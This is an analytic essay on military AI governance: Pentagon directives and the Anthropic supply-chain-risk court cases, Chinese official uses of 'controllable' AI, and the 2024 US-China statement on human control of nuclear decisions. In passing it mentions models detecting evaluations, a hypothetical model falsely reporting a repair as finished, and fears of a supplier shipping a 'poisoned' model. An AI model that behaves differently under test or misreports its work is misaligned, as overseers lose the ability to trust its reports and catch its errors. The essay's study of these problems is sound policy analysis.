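Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual are still in force, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite them because they are its own rules. The five principles of 2020 are also its own, and formally they probably still apply. Hegseth neither mentions nor rescinds them, and Directive 3000.09 still refers to them. The Pentagon's web page about them now has a banner saying that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated, but old news pages often get such banners, so this is weak evidence of repeal. The order to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum is a more serious threat to the principles. A program manager who wanted another month of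 testing could cite the principle that AI be reliable, but would then have to defend the delay to officials whose job is to remove delays.

### Anthropic's two limits

The first big fight over "any lawful use" was with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

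In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that might disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, a problem that better models would make worse. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

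The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

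The Pentagon's argument has force even if one doubts Michael's version of events. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) wrote that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. But a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can ordinarily buy elsewhere, as Anthropic had suggested, and the government went much further.

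On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

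Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly still running in the Maven targeting software. On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

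### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so there are two cases. The older law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that argues openly about a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing.

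According to the technical evidence in her ruling, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and it cannot see what users ask. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, so the company had no technical means to enforce them. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that the company might send a "poisoned" new version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

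The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may hear such challenges. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

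Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had said that it had no remote off switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber". He disagreed with Lin on free speech because he thought the company lost its place as a supplier for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

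In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Katsas's reading seems very broad. If motive is irrelevant, a supplier that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and tells its customer so, might also count as a risk.

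On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been made public by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other business.

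### Control over a supplier and control over a model

If Anthropic had signed on February 27, the Pentagon would have gained the right to use Claude for anything lawful, but Claude would have been just as likely to mistake a school for a barracks. Switching to a model from a company more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have solved this either, since the government conceded that other models are equally opaque. Anthropic's restrictions could keep Claude away from some tasks, if the Pentagon honored them, but they didn't affect how it performed the rest.

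The two kinds of control overlap in training, where a supplier shapes what a model will and won't do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A user can't tell whether a refusal like that is a company's deliberate policy or an accident of training. At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These worries are about how models behave, and excluding one supplier doesn't address them in other suppliers' models.

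The Pentagon's own rules add to the problem. Taking every new version of a model within 30 days means more chances that one could contain something unwelcome, and less time to check each one. Good testing would help protect against both sabotage by a supplier and mistakes by an honest one. Better tools for seeing inside models, a field of research the US government funds, would also help.

The dispute is nevertheless strong evidence of what the Pentagon values. It was willing to give up a model that its secretary admired, in the middle of a war, to establish that a supplier may not set conditions. The sacrifice was real but limited, because Hegseth believed he had plenty of other suppliers, and in April officials were already discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos. There is no public example of the Pentagon giving up a frontier model because it was unsure how the model would behave.

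### The case for speed

Hegseth would probably answer that delay is dangerous too. If a tool spots incoming drones faster than a person can, soldiers may die while it waits six months for authorization. The older software they use in the meantime also has faults, some of which the new version fixes. Testers also can't anticipate everything a real enemy will try. The memorandum therefore calls for operators to get new tools early, report back "within days not years", and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Frontier models can often detect evaluations, so real use may also reveal behavior that a test would miss.

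This is a good argument for office software. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 uses. If three million people each use it once a day, the mistake will occur about 300 times on the first day, mostly in documents that somebody will read before acting on them. If targeting staff use the same model 1,000 times in a campaign, there is about a 90 percent chance that the mistake won't occur at all. The model could still make it in the next campaign, and it might kill people. Even then, it might not be reported, because a strike on the wrong building can look like a success until someone on the ground says otherwise.

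The Patriot missile system's record in 2003 supports both sides. Combat exposed faults that testing had not fixed. But after the first friendly-fire loss, units improvised an untested standby arrangement, and the second loss happened while it was in effect.

Engineers can patch a fault in conventional software and leave the rest of the program alone. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Under the 30-day rule, much of what operators learn about a model's weaknesses may be out of date by the time they learn it. Field reports would be more useful if the Pentagon kept a record of failures and tested each new model for them before releasing it to the troops. This could be done within 30 days, and the memorandum neither forbids nor requires it.

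## What does "controllable" AI mean in Chinese official language?

On March 11, 2026, eight days after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a reporter asked China's defense ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, replied that humans must control all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also objected to using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". Jiang was criticizing Washington, but Chinese officials have asked for "controllable" AI since at least 2017, in plans, ethical codes, speeches and papers for the United Nations. They have meant several different things by the word.

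### Three terms that English blurs

The basic word for "controllable" is *kekong* (可控), from *ke*, "can", and *kong*, "control". It does not specify who has control, which could be a machine's operator, its manufacturer, a regulator or the Communist Party.

It usually appears with *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. English uses "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, so translators have to choose. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo to ensure AI's "security, reliability, and controllability", as worded in the translation of the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In April 2025 he asked for its "safety, reliability, and controllability", in the English version published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, as *At the 20th collective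 study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025). The Chinese words were the same both times (安全、可靠、可控), but someone who read only the English might think Xi's concern had shifted from hackers to accidents.

*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable", refers to not depending on foreign suppliers. Xi used the phrase in 2025 when he asked for Chinese chips and basic software. *Zizhu* means being one's own master. The official English version of the speech, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), describes a system that is "autonomous, controllable and functioning collaboratively", which could easily be misread as a description of how an AI system behaves.

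The confusion gets worse in military writing because 自主 (*zizhu*) is also the Chinese word for "autonomous" weapons (Kania 2020). The word can describe a drone that chooses its own route or a processor whose supply no foreign government can cut off. A contractor who replaces a drone's American chip with a Chinese one makes the drone more *zizhu kekong*, even if the new chip fails more often and makes the drone harder to control in the ordinary sense. Anyone counting how often Chinese texts mention "controllable" AI therefore has to check which phrase each text uses.

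### The word's history before 2025

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the government promises to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The dangers it lists just before that are lost jobs, invasions of privacy, legal problems, trouble in international relations, and effects on government and "social stability". These are mostly harms AI might cause to a society while working as its makers intended. The plan's section on supervision has the same emphasis, with employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one.

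The plan also calls for platforms to test AI systems, evaluations that consider uncertainty and interpretability, and international study of "robot alienation", which probably means robots departing from the purposes people gave them. It presents AI as an instrument of control as well, which the State Council expected to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability.

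In September 2021, a government expert committee issued ethical norms that apply the word to individuals' control over AI. Under the norms, "controllability and trustworthiness" means that people may refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time, and terminate a system's operation (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, CSET translation, 2021). AI must also be "always under human control", a phrase repeated in Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits with Trump. This is close to what engineers mean by controllability. CSET points out that the norms don't specify how anyone will enforce them and mention no penalties.

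Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing in October 2023. It asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to the American chip restrictions of 2022. The initiative therefore combines *kekong* with the grievance behind *zizhu kekong*. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako acknowledges that the initiative stresses human oversight of military AI, but thinks it would be a mistake to see Beijing as a leading defender of humanitarian law for that reason.

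### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

A Politburo study session is a lecture for the Party's top leaders, followed by remarks from Xi. An anonymous analyst in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, explains that preparing one can take months and up to three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually publicize views the leader already holds. Before the 2025 session, the Politburo had held only one on AI, in 2018. The lecturer in 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist who had called AI a double-edged sword.

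Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The published summary of the speech doesn't name an agency, set a threshold or give a deadline. It also doesn't specify whether, for example, a laboratory would measure what each new model can do, a dangerous result would trigger an alarm, or an official would have the power to pull the model from use.

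ChinaTalk's analyst thinks this goes further on safety than the 2018 readout, and possibly further than anything else directly from Xi. The wording resembles a document that the new China AI Safety and Development Association circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The analyst infers that top Party leaders are listening to safety-minded experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. As further evidence, the analyst notes that both professors who have lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks.

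That inference is reasonable, but the ideas weren't new. The 2017 plan had already called for an early warning mechanism and for solutions to emergencies in complex AI scenarios. What was new in 2025 was that Xi himself combined these ideas and called the risks "unprecedented." "Early warning" and "emergency response" are also ordinary terms in Chinese disaster management, which Xue lectured the Politburo on in 2019. Officials could apply them to mass layoffs or a viral rumor as easily as to a model that escapes its operators' control.

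Most of the speech was about catching up. Its headline focused on self-reliance and practical applications, and only one paragraph covered the risks. ChinaTalk's analyst found no particular emphasis on artificial general intelligence and doubted that much would follow, because a similar call from the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, for an AI safety supervision system, had not yet produced anything substantial. The analyst concluded that the leadership's actions would show whether it was serious. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 has since committed the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, though in one general sentence that gives developers no specific duties.

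### Political obedience as a condition of release

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, set much more specific duties for chatbots. They require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid subversive content, pornography, false information, and anything that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with regulators. If a model produces forbidden content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, fix the model by retraining or other means, and report the incident.

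These duties to limit, correct and stop an AI system amount to controllability, with the state's political preferences defining how the system should behave. A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for them. Its title calls them *anquan* requirements, and its list of *anquan* risks begins with violations of core socialist values. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions in a second bank, which it should answer and which include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids politics altogether.

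The government has accepted delays in releasing AI products, mainly to control content. Baidu, China's main search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, once regulators had approved it. Five months was a long wait when ChatGPT was gaining users worldwide.

A model could pass every political question and still be unreliable at other tasks. For example, a model that a city uses to schedule water pipe repairs might state the official position on Taiwan correctly but report a repair as finished when nobody had done it, and the question banks would not detect the error. The interim measures also exempt AI that organizations develop or use without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a company's internal models or the army's. Regulators discuss the loss of human control separately in the voluntary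 AI Safety Governance Framework.

Still, the content rules gave Chinese regulators practice in testing models before release and ordering companies to change them. Officials could use the same procedures to check for other kinds of misbehavior.

### What China tells the United Nations about weapons

Four years before Jiang's press conference, China set out its view of military AI in a paper for a UN weapons conference in Geneva. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Countries should also train operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. The English text calls for "security,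 reliability and manageability", while other official translations use "controllability" instead of "manageability".

The paper also has a diplomatic agenda. It calls on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and objects to "overstretching the notion of national security", which is how Beijing usually describes American technology restrictions. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), in the state newspaper China Daily, presented the paper as an effort to lead international security governance. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible player. The Chinese paper addresses "countries" in general and does not describe what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does to keep its own weapons under control.

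China was more precise about what it would ban in 2022. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gives the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- They carry enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
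- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations.

China proposes banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, because one that nobody can stop and that fires at anything would be as dangerous to the army that released it as to the enemy. China could therefore support this ban while giving up almost no military capability.

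The desert drone discussed under the Pentagon's directive, which searches a fixed area for missile launchers for two hours, would not count as unacceptable. It attacks only launchers and doesn't learn as it goes, so it lacks at least two of the characteristics. It might not count as acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and they couldn't if an enemy jammed the drone's radio. China's wording is stricter here than the Pentagon's, which lets an approved weapon carry on within its limits after losing contact. But the working paper leaves each country to decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons, and presumably the country that owns a weapon fitting neither category can also decide what to do about it.

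Mako thinks that requiring all five at once draws a "remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many of the systems China is developing. He reads China's version of human control as closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each attack. Chinese delegates dispute that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an article, based on interviews with them, which reports that they think rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human control possible. The fifth characteristic gives them some support. It is a real worry that a weapon that learns could develop beyond what its designers expected, and Chinese diplomats were raising it well before most governments talked about losing control of AI. It appears in China's April 2018 paper, which Lawfare also criticized for defining autonomous weapons very narrowly.

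China's position was broader in 2016, when *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* warned that lethal autonomous weapons cannot effectively distinguish soldiers from civilians and would make wars more frequent, and supported a binding protocol on their use. By October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature", after countries agree on definitions and scope. A few weeks later, 156 states voted for a UN resolution urging progress on such an instrument. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

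A conference in Geneva agreed on more talks in November 2026 and left open whether any future measures would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. As long as they object, China doesn't have to show whether it would sign a binding agreement.

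### What Chinese officers and engineers tell each other

Papers for foreign diplomats are weak evidence of what an army thinks, so researchers have turned to Chinese defense journals, whose authors write mainly for colleagues. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most relevant study. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He discarded irrelevant results and read all 130 remaining articles.

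Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to building or using military AI, and he recorded the worries and recommendations in each. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the military, the defense industry or other government bodies.

Many of the authors don't trust the technology. They describe the AI of the time as "weak", meaning it can handle specific tasks with clear boundaries but cannot make value judgments or tell combatants from civilians. The most common reason for their distrust seems to be that nobody can explain why a neural network gives the answer it does. Bresnick's table of example worries has eight entries on explainability, three on reliability and only two on controllability. One is that armies need to restrict military AI because they may not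 be able to control it, and the other is that humans may never fully control AI systems, which could endanger society.

Their reasons are familiar from the American debate. They fear accidental wars, escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on their own forces, and they expect soldiers to avoid weapons they don't trust. Some problems are more specific to China. The country hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others want the PLA to adopt common standards for testing intelligent weapons, which it apparently lacked, but admit that tests could never cover every situation in a war.

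Several authors worry that jamming will cut the links between drones and their operators, and some of them would respond by giving the drones more autonomy, which would make control harder. An operator can't call back a drone that the enemy has cut off, so the drone either stops working or decides for itself. The promise that humans can suspend an AI system "at any time" may be most likely to fail in this situation, and the authors have military reasons for letting it fail.

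Bresnick acknowledges that the PLA authors may not know about secret programs and that censors may have removed some articles, and he does not claim that commanders listen to these authors. His search terms probably also affect the results, since people who write about strategic stability tend to be worried about it. He counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but it may count some ordinary wish lists as admissions of weakness. The articles end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so they are very limited evidence of what PLA authors think of large language models.

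Even the worried authors mostly want China to go ahead. They believe the United States is in the lead and AI is China's best chance of overtaking it. In one of the 140 articles that *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws on, an engineer at a state electronics company wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up".

### How quickly the PLA is buying

Purchasing records suggest that the PLA is in a hurry. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, examined the PLA's requests for proposals for AI to help find targets and support commanders' decisions. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which the report interprets as an emphasis on experiments and prototypes. The American services routinely take that long just to authorize new software for their networks.

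According to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, a related study used 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024, or about four a day. State-owned companies still lead, but CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* finds that newer private suppliers play a substantial role and may be speeding the spread of AI through the armed forces.

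These records are better evidence that the PLA is in a hurry than that it has weapons in the field. A small prototype contract is a cheap way to test whether something works, and a careful army would sign many of them. Kania warned in 2020 that outsiders find it difficult to judge how sophisticated China's "autonomous" systems are. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* mentions several things that may also slow the PLA down: its dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and a centralized style of command that may not suit AI systems that advise on decisions.

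There is no public evidence that the PLA has delayed or canceled an AI system because it was hard to control. There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon's senior reviews have done this, but the Pentagon has published its review procedure. Mako notes that China is obliged by treaty to review the legality of new weapons but reveals almost nothing about how it does so.

### Two ways to read the word

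One reading is that a one-party state can't tolerate AI it doesn't control. The PLA is the Party's armed force, and the Party's rule rests partly on controlling it. An AI system that gave commanders advice nobody could explain would put an unsupervised influence in the chain of command. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, describes how the leadership also counts social stability and national security among the things AI could threaten. On this view, Xi's call for early warning and the engineers' complaints about unexplainable systems come from the same fear, and the Party willingly accepts the drawbacks of the PLA's centralized command.

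The other reading is that *kekong* mostly refers to other concerns. The rules the state enforces are about content, *zizhu kekong* is about foreign chips, and the UN papers would require China to give up very little. China has also signed agreeable texts before without acting on them. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), from the American research organization CNA, noted that China had accepted UNESCO guidelines against mass surveillance but did not expect it to end its own mass surveillance.

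Both readings fit some of the texts. The second fits most of the public ones better, but it doesn't explain the defense journals well, since their writers gain nothing diplomatically by telling colleagues that a Chinese weapon might fire on Chinese troops. The first is right that the Party has a strong motive to control AI, but that doesn't mean the Party will be good at it. If officers risk their careers by admitting that a system failed, their superiors will hear about fewer failures, and the leadership may end up with AI that looks controllable only in reports. The Party also fears falling behind the United States, and it could easily decide that this danger is more urgent than losing control of AI.

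### What would tell them apart

The clearest evidence that "controllable" means more than censorship would come if Chinese regulators delayed a popular domestic model for ignoring commands to stop or concealing its mistakes, even though it had passed every political test. A rule covering models used inside companies, where the public never sees the output, would also suggest the broader meaning. If assessments continue to consist mainly of political questions, it becomes more likely that "controllable" mainly means censorship.

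The monitoring and emergency system that Xi asked for could also clarify much of what "controllable" means, depending on who runs it. Engineers with access to unreleased models and the authority to shut them down would look for different things than a propaganda office that watches for rumors. Budgets, job advertisements and published incident reports would show which kind of system China is building.

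Researchers may be able to learn more from the military's purchasing records than they have so far. A request for proposals that requires a working stop function, an error rate under jamming, or tests by someone other than the supplier would be evidence that the PLA's buyers share the engineers' worries. Knowing what happens when a product fails those tests would be even more useful. RAND (2026) has compiled more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. A count like Bresnick's on articles from that period would show whether officers trust language models more than they trusted the older systems.

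At the UN, China could drop its requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics to be banned. If it agreed to ban any lethal weapon that people can't stop once it has started, the ban would cover some of the drones that Chinese authors want for battlefields where signals are jammed.

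## What did the United States and China agree about nuclear launch decisions in 2024?

The United States and China disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban, but both say that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They first said so together on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met during a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Peru. Biden had two months left in office, and Donald Trump had already been elected to succeed him.

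According to the White House readout (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also thought their countries should develop other military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The main Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". It leaves out the points about developing military AI prudently and addressing the risks of AI systems. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in nearly the American wording. Beijing apparently had no objection to them but didn't consider them essential to the main text.

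Neither government's English version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, although both place it next to their remarks on AI. The Chinese-language readout by Han Mo and Yang Yijun of the state news agency Xinhua links the two more closely by attaching the nuclear clause to a sentence about AI cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the link explicit by adding the words "instead of AI".

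The United States and China signed no document in Lima. Their readouts were closer to a joint statement than most pairs of readouts are, because two governments rarely choose the same words by accident. When a reporter suggested that officials had negotiated the sentence in advance, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, and now they did.

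### Why Sullivan thought it mattered

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan called the sentence the first such statement by the two countries. He didn't think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control of nuclear weapons was a straightforward principle to start with.

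He described the agreement as a step in nuclear risk reduction, which helps states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and not as arms control, which limits how many weapons they have and where they put them. He said it was up to China whether to take further steps. When a reporter asked if he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

### What each side had said before Lima

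The United States already had a policy of human control over nuclear launch decisions before 2024. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Three months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a matching commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper describes human control as "long-standing policy" and also commits the three countries to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis.

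The Western formula requires people to stay involved in the critical parts of "informing and executing" a launch decision, which covers much more than the decision itself. Informing a president includes working out whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile, and executing the decision includes getting a valid order to a submarine crew.

The United States tried to get other countries to adopt this formula, with mixed results. In February 2023 the State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of voluntary commitments that any state could endorse. It included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments began endorsing that November did not. US policy on its own weapons stayed the same. Removing the clause may have made states more willing to endorse the declaration, since most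 of those that did have no nuclear weapons, but the United States also lost a chance to make the formula an international norm. China did not endorse either version.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to hold. The talks produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. In July, China suspended separate arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before Lima.

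In September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the summit's "Blueprint for Action" called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China didn't, although it had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023.

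When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed in two months, he told the reporter to ask the Chinese. China's position may have changed less than it seemed. The Seoul blueprint covers informing and executing a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision, so China may have rejected the broader commitment and accepted the narrower one. But the blueprint had many other provisions that Beijing might have disliked, and a sentence agreed between two presidents also gives China the status of an equal to the United States, which a conference document doesn't. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the Chinese readout put the nuclear line at the very end of its main text, and suggested that this might reflect Beijing's reluctance.

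### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence clearly excludes a machine that detects an attack and launches nuclear weapons on its own. It is vague about other cases because neither government has defined "human control" or "the decision".

A president could order in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if sensors ever detect nuclear explosions in the capital. A human would have made the decision, but possibly years before the attack and without knowing anything about it. A lawyer could defend the order by pointing to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which also allows human judgment to come before a weapon has found its target. Most people would probably say the order breached what Biden and Xi affirmed, but the wording of their statement doesn't settle whether it would.

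The agreement also doesn't restrict AI that interprets warning data, drafts attack plans, picks targets or recommends a response, as long as a person makes the final choice. Nor does it cover conventional strikes, even though an AI-planned attack on a command bunker could frighten the other side into using nuclear weapons. And affirming a "need" is weaker than promising that one "will" do something, as the American policy of 2022 does.

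### A false alarm

A nuclear-armed state might use AI in its early warning system. Satellites would look for the heat of rocket engines, and a model would classify every heat source they found, including forest fires and gas flares. During a crisis, the model might report with 98 percent confidence that 40 missiles were on their way. If the missiles were real, they would land in 30 minutes.

Officers take five minutes to check the report, and aides take another five to reach the president and explain it. The president then has ten minutes to decide, because the military needs the last ten to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Suppose the president orders a launch, but there were no incoming missiles and the model had misclassified sunlight on high clouds.

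A human decided to use nuclear weapons, so both countries could say that the Lima principle had held. But the model supplied both the president's information about the attack and the deadline, so the president could only choose whether to believe the model.

The 98 percent figure would have made that harder. If the model examines 1,000 heat sources a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 in an ordinary year, false alarms will outnumber real attacks by 365 to one. A president who knew this would be very skeptical of an alarm. In a crisis, though, an attack might be a hundred times more likely, which would cut the ratio to less than four to one, and nobody would know the true ratio.

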